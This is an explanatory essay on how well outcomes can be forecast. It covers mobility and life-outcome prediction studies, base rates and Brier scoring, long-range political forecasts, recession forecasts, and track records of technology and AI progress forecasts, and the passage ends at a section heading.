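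The ceiling is uncertain. The typical user's location was unknown for about 70% of hours, so the researchers had to extrapolate, though they checked their method on 100 people with complete records. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) reports that standard entropy estimates tend to be too high when records are short, which makes the ceiling too low. But a later team got a lower ceiling, 81% to 85%, after accounting for how far a person can travel in the time available.

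The main reason for the high figure is that people mostly stay where they are. In *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2018) used phones to record the locations of 454 Danish university students every 15 minutes. The prediction that a student would be in the same 50-meter square 15 minutes later was right about 70% of the time. A statistical model that learned each student's habits did no better.

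When the researchers ignored the time students stayed in one place and asked only where each would go next, the ceiling on accuracy fell from about 95% to 68%, and the model's actual accuracy fell to about 40%. Between a fifth and a quarter of all moves were to places the student had not visited before during the study, so a forecaster who knew only the student's past locations could not have named them.

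Such a ceiling applies only to forecasters who have nothing but the location history. A friend who knows you have a dentist's appointment at three can beat it. So much of the missing 7% in the phone study would be predictable to anyone who could read the person's calendar.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Predicting how a child's life will turn out is much harder than predicting where someone will be in an hour. Social scientists have followed several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents, in a project then called the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study. They interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's reading and vocabulary, and visited their homes. By the time the children were nine, the researchers had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

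In 2017 the organizers of a contest held back the new data from age 15 and invited researchers to predict six outcomes: the child's grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. Teams received the outcomes for half of the families, used them to build models, and predicted the outcomes for the rest. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

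All 160 teams had the same data and the same scoring rule, and none could see the outcomes for the families in the final test. With this *common task* design, one team might predict badly because it chose a poor method, but that explanation is less likely if all the teams predict badly, because their approaches ranged from sociological theory to machine learning.

The organizers scored them with R², a skill score whose baseline predicts the average for everyone. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than the baseline's. About 6% of families were evicted, and predicting 6% for every family gives a Brier score of 0.056. The best model would have lowered that to roughly 0.054.

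The winning models were also only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. Many teams did worse than this regression despite having thousands of variables to choose from.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two sets of predictions that differed most were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes. The teams also predicted poorly for the same families, mostly those whose child had unusually high or low grades and those that had an eviction or a layoff.

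Six outcomes is a small sample, and machine learning has improved since 2017. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, therefore used data on the same children to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, R² was 0.01 higher than with a single-variable regression. The study used standard methods rather than the newest ones, and an expert working on one outcome might do better. But on the outcomes that both the study and the original contest predicted, accuracy was similar.

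### Why routines and averages are easier

Some of the 484 outcomes were quite predictable. R² was 0.62 for the child's height, 0.53 for household income and 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent. These outcomes change slowly or follow a regular course. For height, a regression that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did just as well as the thousands of models.

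Averages are easier to predict than single facts. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for outcomes that combined several survey answers, such as a hardship score covering hunger, eviction and unpaid bills, compared with 0.02 for the rest. A family may miss one bill because a letter got lost, but accidents like that partly cancel out over many questions.

They also cancel out over many people. Suppose each of 4,000 families has a 6% chance of eviction. If the evictions are independent, a forecaster can be about 95% sure that between 210 and 270 families will be evicted, without knowing which ones. In a recession many families get into trouble at once, so the true range is wider. Insurers rely on the same averaging to make a steady profit from events that their customers can't predict.

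A turning point in one person's life is hard to predict because it breaks with that person's past, so the status quo forecast gets it wrong, and there are no other cases to average it with. The rule that a student will stay where she is is right most of the time but misses every move she makes. Models of eviction and layoffs fail in much the same way, by giving nearly everyone a low probability.

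### Missing data or chance?

A model may miss a turning point because nobody recorded the warning signs or because there weren't any. To investigate why predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families from the Challenge for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They chose many children whose grades had been far above or below the best model's prediction, and the person leading each interview did not know which children these were.

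Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's squared error into two parts. Suppose two children have identical records but end up with grade averages of 2.5 and 3.5. The best prediction for both is 3.0, but the model predicts 2.8. Its average squared error is 0.29, of which 0.04 comes from predicting 2.8 instead of 3.0. They call this part "learning error", and data from more families or a better method could reduce it. The other 0.25 comes from the difference between the two children's averages, and no method can remove it without more information about them. They call this part "irreducible error", but it is broader than irreducible uncertainty as defined earlier, because a better survey could have recorded differences between some of these children.

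One girl, called Hennessey in the study, had a grade average of 1.25, although the model predicted 2.71. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant of the four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Another girl, Lola, did much better than predicted, with an average of 3.75 instead of 3.04. An elderly neighbor had got her ready for school while her mother was in trouble, and her grandparents later took in Lola and her mother. A more detailed survey could have recorded both girls' circumstances.

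No survey at age nine could have recorded what happened later to two other children. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one semester doing his schoolwork in the basement, where he played video games. His GPA that term was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered once his mother brought him back upstairs.

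These stories show how predictions can go wrong, but not how often each cause is responsible. Once the outcome is known, it is easy to find an event that seems to explain it, but many children with kind neighbors get poor grades. The interviewers also did not find a short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions much better. Asking about everything would make the model harder to estimate, because a model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise combinations has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had outcomes for only 2,121 families.

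Different kinds of data may help with some outcomes. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, researchers had language models read essays by British children born in 1958. The models predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. But these are stable traits and long-run results, rather than events such as an eviction.

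A Dutch contest tested whether far more data would help researchers predict a single event. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to use data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Others used government registers of income, education, housing and family ties for the whole age group, about 6 million people.

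The best survey model identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of its predictions that someone would have a child were correct. The best register model identified 64%, but only 55% of its predictions of a child were correct. The organizers combined the two percentages into an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The survey model scored 0.76 and the register model 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier, but the survey model stayed slightly ahead after the organizers corrected for this. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.57 on the registers. Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people improved it little, so a shortage of cases was not the main problem.

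A model that used only the survey respondents' answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64, better than most of the submissions. Although people may be overconfident about their theses, their forecasts about having children contained information that decades of official records did not.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which everyone's plans were known and never changed, and only chance determined when a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy survived, and whether contraception failed. A model given everyone's age, plans and partnership status scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the simulated survey, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, which is 0.24 short of perfect. The simulation suggests that reproductive chance alone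 accounts for 0.06 to 0.14 of that shortfall, or between a quarter and a little over half, though this is only a rough guide because F1 scores can't be divided exactly by cause.

The true share could be smaller, since genetic or medical data might predict some of what the simulation treats as luck. It could also be larger, because the simulated couples never split up, change their minds or put off trying. Chance affects those events too, but researchers have nothing like reproductive biology that would let them calculate how much.

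## How do distance in time and the rarity of change affect accuracy?

It is easy to predict where a student will be in 15 minutes because she probably won't have moved. Many forecasts about public affairs are accurate for the same reason. Most governments stay in power from one month to the next, and most borders don't change in a decade, so someone who predicts no change will usually be right.

### How often the answer is "No"

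Forecasting websites mostly ask whether something will happen, and it usually doesn't. By late 2019, only about 29% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus had resolved "Yes", according to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), 38% of about 210,000 Kalshi markets up to the end of 2025 resolved "Yes". The share was 31% for political markets on Polymarket. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), it was only 12% for a set of 200 questions, most of them from Polymarket.

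These shares depend partly on how people word and divide the questions. An election with ten candidates can become ten questions, and nine must resolve "No" even if the government changes hands. In a sample of 300 Kalshi questions from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), 60% of questions about companies resolved "Yes", but only 21% of those about elections did. The status quo is sometimes a "Yes", as with a question about whether a prime minister will last the year. So "No" often means that nothing changed, but not always.

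A low share of "Yes" answers makes good scores cheap. Suppose that 10% of a set of questions resolve "Yes", and someone answers 10% to all of them. Her squared gap is 0.81 on one question in ten and 0.01 on the other nine, so her Brier score is

0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

That score looks much better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%, but she has shown no insight into any of the questions. A forecaster who always gives the base rate *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.106 for the set in which 12% of questions resolved "Yes".

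Knowing the base rate isn't enough to make money, because other traders know it too. Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* describes a program that only bought "No". Its creator acknowledged that it had to pay less than 73 cents per contract to profit in the long run, and he kept losing money.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Suppose Dana scores 0.08 on questions of which 10% resolve "Yes", and Eli scores 0.15 on questions of which half do. Eli has the better skill score, even though Dana's raw score is about half of his and lower is better. Always giving the base rate would have scored 0.09 on her questions and 0.25 on his, so her skill score is 0.11 and his is 0.40. An organizer can therefore make forecasters look very good or very bad by choosing to ask about many unlikely disasters or only about close elections.

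This makes some impressive Brier scores hard to interpret. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis of 7,661 markets from April 2026, reports a score of 0.025 one day before the outcome and 0.042 thirty days before. In the IARPA tournament, the superforecasters averaged 0.125 in a question's first week, about three times Polymarket's thirty-day score. The analysis warns against this comparison, and the two sets of questions differed in difficulty, since IARPA had removed questions with obvious answers and Polymarket had not.

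Question choice can even make the distant future look easier to predict than the near future. PredictionBook is a website where hobbyists record forecasts on any subject they like. The Effective Altruism Forum analysis sorted 47,548 of these forecasts by *forecast horizon*, the time between a forecast and the event. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead, 0.149 for three to five years, and 0.140 for more than five years.

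This is probably because people asked different questions about the distant future. They might ask whether a bill will pass next month, but whether humans will land on Mars in the next decade, which is easier to answer despite being further away. On any one question, forecasts usually get better as the date approaches. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within each group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined.

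The PredictionBook users also overestimated how likely events were to happen, especially events further in the future. The analysis suggests that they were reluctant to give a low probability to an event that sounded plausible and had years to occur. Le found a similar pattern among traders. More than a month ahead, prices tend to be too close to 50%, so contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely ones too little. In political markets this is true even a week before the outcome, when a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 83%.

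### A simple model of persistence

Suppose that something has the same chance *h* of changing every year. The probability that it survives the first year is 1 − *h*. The probability that it survives two years is (1 − *h*)², and the probability that it survives *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t*.

If the status quo has a 2% chance of ending each year, it has about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of lasting 25 years. Its chance of lasting stays above 50% through year 34.

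The table shows the Brier score of a forecaster who knows that the yearly chance is 2% but can't tell one case from another.

| Years ahead | Chance that the status quo survives | Brier score from knowing only the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.15 |
| 25 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.12 |

The score gets worse for about 34 years, even though the forecaster makes no mistakes and the world becomes no more turbulent. Then it improves, because change has become the safer bet. A person who can't say whether a government will fall this year can be almost certain that it won't be in power in a century. (She would do much worse if someone asked what will replace it.)

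The model assumes that the yearly chance is constant, is the same for every case, and is known to the forecaster. All three can be wrong. A war or a depression can raise the risk to many countries at once, and faster technical change, including change caused by AI, could raise it permanently.

Assuming that every case is alike can make change look more likely over long periods than it is. Suppose that half of a group of borders are completely stable and the other half have a 4% yearly chance of changing. The average chance in the first year is 2%. If every border had that same 2% chance each year, 60% would survive 25 years. In the mixed group 68% survive, because as the fragile borders change, more of those remaining are stable. Similarly, if a forecaster doesn't know which kind a single border is, each year without change is some evidence that it is stable.

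### From 60 days to five years

Tetlock's first large study included questions about the next one, three and five years. Tetlock and colleagues report that accuracy fell with distance in time for both specialists and generalists, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event. They add that the study did not show that forecasting beyond three to five years is futile, because it presented no data directly on that question.

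Over shorter periods, better forecasters stay accurate further ahead. Barbara Mellers and colleagues compared superforecasters with other volunteers in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). According to the Hindustan Times, they found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Kokotajlo quotes a similar comparison from Tetlock's later book, in which superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than regular forecasters were at 100. The numbers may differ because the first comparison covers only the ability to tell the two kinds of events apart.

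On IARPA's questions, the best forecasters had an advantage equivalent to more than six months of lead time. But the tournament's questions usually resolved within a year, and Kokotajlo warns that the result may not hold for other kinds of questions, so it doesn't establish a general rule that the best forecasters can predict five times as far ahead. Few people have tested forecasts over longer periods, because researchers have to wait so long for the answers.

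### The 25-year forecasts

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few dozen people for forecasts that he could not fully score until 2022. He chose events that were rare but not too rare, to avoid questions that he and his colleagues thought were impossible to answer, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each candidate on a list would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The lists had 21 candidates each time, including Pakistan, Iran, Japan, Sweden and "any terrorist group". The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Canada or a shift in the line between Russia and Ukraine.

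Tetlock counted people as specialists if they studied the subject for a living. There were 4 specialists on nuclear weapons in 1988, and 11 on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders in 1997. Everyone spent about a minute on each country. They chose probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and were told to round down to 0% if that was closer than 10%. As a result, 65% of all the answers were 0%.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the Brier scores with two baselines. One was the status quo forecast, which gives every change a probability of 0%. The other was unusually demanding because it gave every case the actual base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

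| Subject | Years ahead | Share that changed | Status quo forecast | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
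| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over five years, the nuclear specialists' forecasts were only as accurate as predicting no change, since almost nothing changed. Over 25 years, their forecasts had half the error of simply predicting the base rate, a skill score of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for non-specialists. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists.

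When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and non-specialists 45% of the time. The specialists therefore did not succeed by giving every country a high chance.

Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Both groups beat the base rate at 5 and 10 years, with skill scores of about a third, but the score fell to about 0.12 at 25 years. Each extra year also added two and a half times as much error as it did in forecasts about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suspect this is because bomb-making is better understood than secession.

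Tetlock and colleagues rescored the nuclear forecasts on harder cases only, because easy ones might have inflated the specialists' scores. Any newspaper reader in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil, and a specialist who did so got a perfect score each time. The specialists kept their lead when the hard cases were just the three countries that went nuclear (India, Pakistan and North Korea), but that test proves little because anyone who gave high probabilities would score well. They also kept it when the hard cases included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which is stronger evidence because those four countries did not go nuclear.

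The small number of events is a more serious problem. The 12% in the table represents five cases, but Pakistan and North Korea each count twice because both groups judged them. India and Pakistan also tested their weapons one after the other in the same year. The specialists' long-range record therefore rests on three countries and perhaps two independent events. The significance tests treat every combination of country and period as a separate case, 126 in all, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

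A single outcome also can't show which group's forecasts were closer to the true risk. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-specialists put it at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. Had there been a nuclear war in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-specialists.

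The forecasts also allow a check on the persistence model. Someone who gives a change a 10% chance within five years, and thinks the risk is constant, should give it 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, within 25 years. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more raised it by less than this formula requires for 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that these forecasters stayed too close to their first number.

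That criticism may be too harsh. A forecaster who is unsure whether a border is fragile or stable should raise her estimate by less than the formula requires, because a border that survives the first few years is more likely to be a stable one. Four of the nine border changes, affecting 10% of the borders, happened in the first five years, and the other five took the next twenty. If every border had carried the same constant risk, 41% would have changed by 2022, but only 23% had.

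### Recessions

The 25-year forecasts concerned things that seldom change. An economy's size is also quite stable, so anyone can predict next year's output to within a few percent by repeating this year's figure. Economists who forecast growth have a harder job because they have to predict those few percent, and people most want to know whether growth will be negative.

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters generally expected a recession year to differ from other years, but they greatly underestimated how bad it would be until the year was almost over. Private forecasters and official bodies performed almost identically. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that the average private forecast had predicted only five of 153 recessions by April of the year before.

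The International Monetary Fund's own record is little better. The economist Andrew Brigden found that the fund's spring forecasts projected fewer than a quarter of the slumps that occurred that same year. The slumps it predicted early were in places such as Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru. He wrote on his firm's website that since 1988 the fund had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

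One cause is that the usual models put a lot of weight on recent growth when predicting future growth, as *Estimating Ireland’s Probability of a Recession* (2023), from Ireland's fiscal watchdog, explains. This works well in most years but fails at the start of a downturn. Economists have looked for better warning signs and have focused most on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

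Another cause may be psychological. The economist William Nordhaus suggested that forecasters are slow to absorb news, whether good or bad. This fits the finding by An and colleagues that forecasters also missed strong booms. If they were merely afraid to deliver bad news, they should have been better at predicting booms.

But the count of five out of 153 understates economists' skill. The 63 countries averaged about one recession every ten years over the 23 years studied, and even a well-informed person will seldom think such a rare event more likely than not. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. Her average forecast is growth of 1.5%. If a recession follows, her forecast will count as a miss, although she thought a recession three times as likely as usual.

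A probability forecast can show a rising risk of recession that a single growth figure would hide. When the Strait of Hormuz closed during the 2026 Iran war, prediction markets raised the chance of a US recession that year from about 25% to about 35%, according to Asterisk. An economist who agreed with that estimate might still have published a forecast of modest growth.

Averages across economists also hide disagreement. Econbrowser's *Who’s Forecasting a (Technical*) Recession?* reviews a Wall Street Journal survey from early December 2007, the month the US recession began. Three of the 52 economists predicted at least two quarters of shrinking output, and another four predicted at least one. We would need these seven economists' forecasts from other years to tell whether they had insight or were habitual pessimists.

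Economists have raised false alarms too. In October 2022, economists in the same newspaper's survey put the chance of a US recession within a year at 63% on average, and none came. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.40, while a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01. One bad year doesn't settle how good economists are, but it does show that a fair test must count false alarms as well as missed recessions, because a forecaster who predicted a recession every year would never miss one.

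## How well have people forecast new technology, including AI?

Economists can build up a track record on recessions because they recur, but each invention arrives only once. To judge technology forecasts, researchers have had to collect predictions from old books and reports and check which came true.

### One hundred inventions by the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to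 homes, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes this to the steady fall in costs and growth in capability of computers and communications equipment, which had already begun by 1967 and continued. Other trends faltered. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone who had projected the recent pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Extending trends therefore works well only when forecasters know which ones will last.

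Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They described the 25 less likely inventions on a second list as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities of up to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave the items on the main list higher probabilities than that, probably over 90%. If they gave each of the 100 items a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each item a 50% chance.

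### Why scores range from 14% to 76%

Forecasts of military technology seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for near misses, and the forecasts averaged 0.76. Those about sensors, computing and communication averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armor and vehicles. This difference fits what Albright found.

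Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues required the technology to arrive near the predicted date, give or take 30% of the forecast horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 therefore counted only if the technology arrived between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as successful if anyone in any advanced country had fully tested the technology, put it on sale or used it experimentally by 2020. They also removed the forecasters' hedges, so "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available".

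Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which is a more serious limitation. A forecaster who correctly names ten future weapons but misses the one that decides the next war would get a perfect score. Studies like this can show whether the items on a forecaster's list came true, but not whether the list covered the range of what was coming.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed studies of long-range forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and most studies have no baseline for judging whether the forecasts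 were easy. Many forecasters also had little reason to take care, because nobody planned to check their work. A new study that Muehlhauser commissioned had some of the same problems.

### "Fine" or 7%?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people have a terrible record of predicting the distant future. For Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Arb Research scored predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

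| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring unclear cases | Share right, counting unclear cases as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky called the overall forecasting record of the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "fine" for people who were mostly guessing off the cuff. He was impressed by Asimov, less so by Clarke and not at all by Heinlein, who got only 1 of his 18 difficult predictions clearly right. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

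The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist predictions*. He took futurists from a Wikipedia list and graded their predictions as literally written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers have claimed he is 86% accurate, got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

Luu counts a near miss as a miss, while Karnofsky leaves it out, but that choice can explain only 3 to 9 percentage points of the gap (see the last column of the table). Luu also does not score statements that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend will grow somewhat, whereas Arb marked some of these as right. The largest difference is probably that the two assessments cover different people.

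Kurzweil is the only futurist whom both Karnofsky and Luu discuss. Volunteers had graded his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from true to false. Across all the grades, Karnofsky found almost three times as many "false" and "weakly false" ones as "true" and "weakly true" ones. Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, and only 3 of 105 predictions came out as "true". Both thought Kurzweil had been wrong far more often than right, though Karnofsky gave him more credit for boldness.

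A share of correct predictions is hard to interpret because forecasters choose how bold to be. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, or 48%. Kahn and Wiener got a similar share right, 45%, over 33 years, even though 33 years is harder to foresee than one. People who write predictions for an audience probably avoid the obvious and the absurd, and roughly half of what remains tends to come true.

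Karnofsky's evidence shows that people can make long-range predictions that are neither obvious nor hopeless. Luu's evidence shows that a famous, confident futurist may be wrong nine times out of ten. He also found that the least accurate futurists explained everything with one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, much like Tetlock's hedgehogs. People with detailed knowledge of a subject did better, but Luu picked those examples from memory because he knew they had done well.

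### Early predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed 95 predictions, some from as early as the 1950s, of when machines would match human intelligence. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from those of predictions that had already failed. Whoever was predicting, the most common answer was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. (Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the joke that people always expect AI to arrive just before they die.)

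People in different decades have kept saying "about 20 years", so their answers are little help in estimating the actual date. Armstrong and Sotala argued that we should not expect experts to do well at this task. Their results concern a single distant milestone that people define in different ways. Later researchers asked about nearer, more precisely defined milestones.

### The 2022 tournament

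In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the first 38 questions to resolve. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

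| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

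Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology because they were more optimistic about both.

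Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual did no better than predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individuals' forecasts and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but no better than extending the trend.

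### AI forecasts since 2025

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
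| Score on FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
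| AI solves a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most about the first two subjects, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open math problem by the end of 2027. The leaders of AI companies, whom many people accuse of hype, were only slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, when they said something would happen in six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

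Todd chose which forecasts to review, and the forecasts in other collections look less bad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast was close on most tests, and the clear misses were underestimates. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 points too low.

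Superforecasters were not always the most cautious group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they expected AI to beat their own forecasting benchmark by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. The Hindustan Times reports that a July 2026 analysis suggested AI had already matched that benchmark.

### Grading AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the best-known aggressive forecast, *AI 2027*, in 2025. It is a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress through 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measures with numerical predictions were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%, which would make it 13 to 17 months.

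The scenario underestimated how fast AI companies' income would grow. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year by then.

Although progress has run behind the scenario, its authors were not necessarily badly wrong, because they described the course they thought most likely and their median forecast was later. They were grading their own work, but some of their critics have also been impressed. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had studied the authors' models before publication, expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, one of them wrote that many of its predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. Three of the scenario's authors had moved toward FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and two moved back in early 2026.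 The scenario's boldest predictions are about 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

### What a technology can do and what it changes

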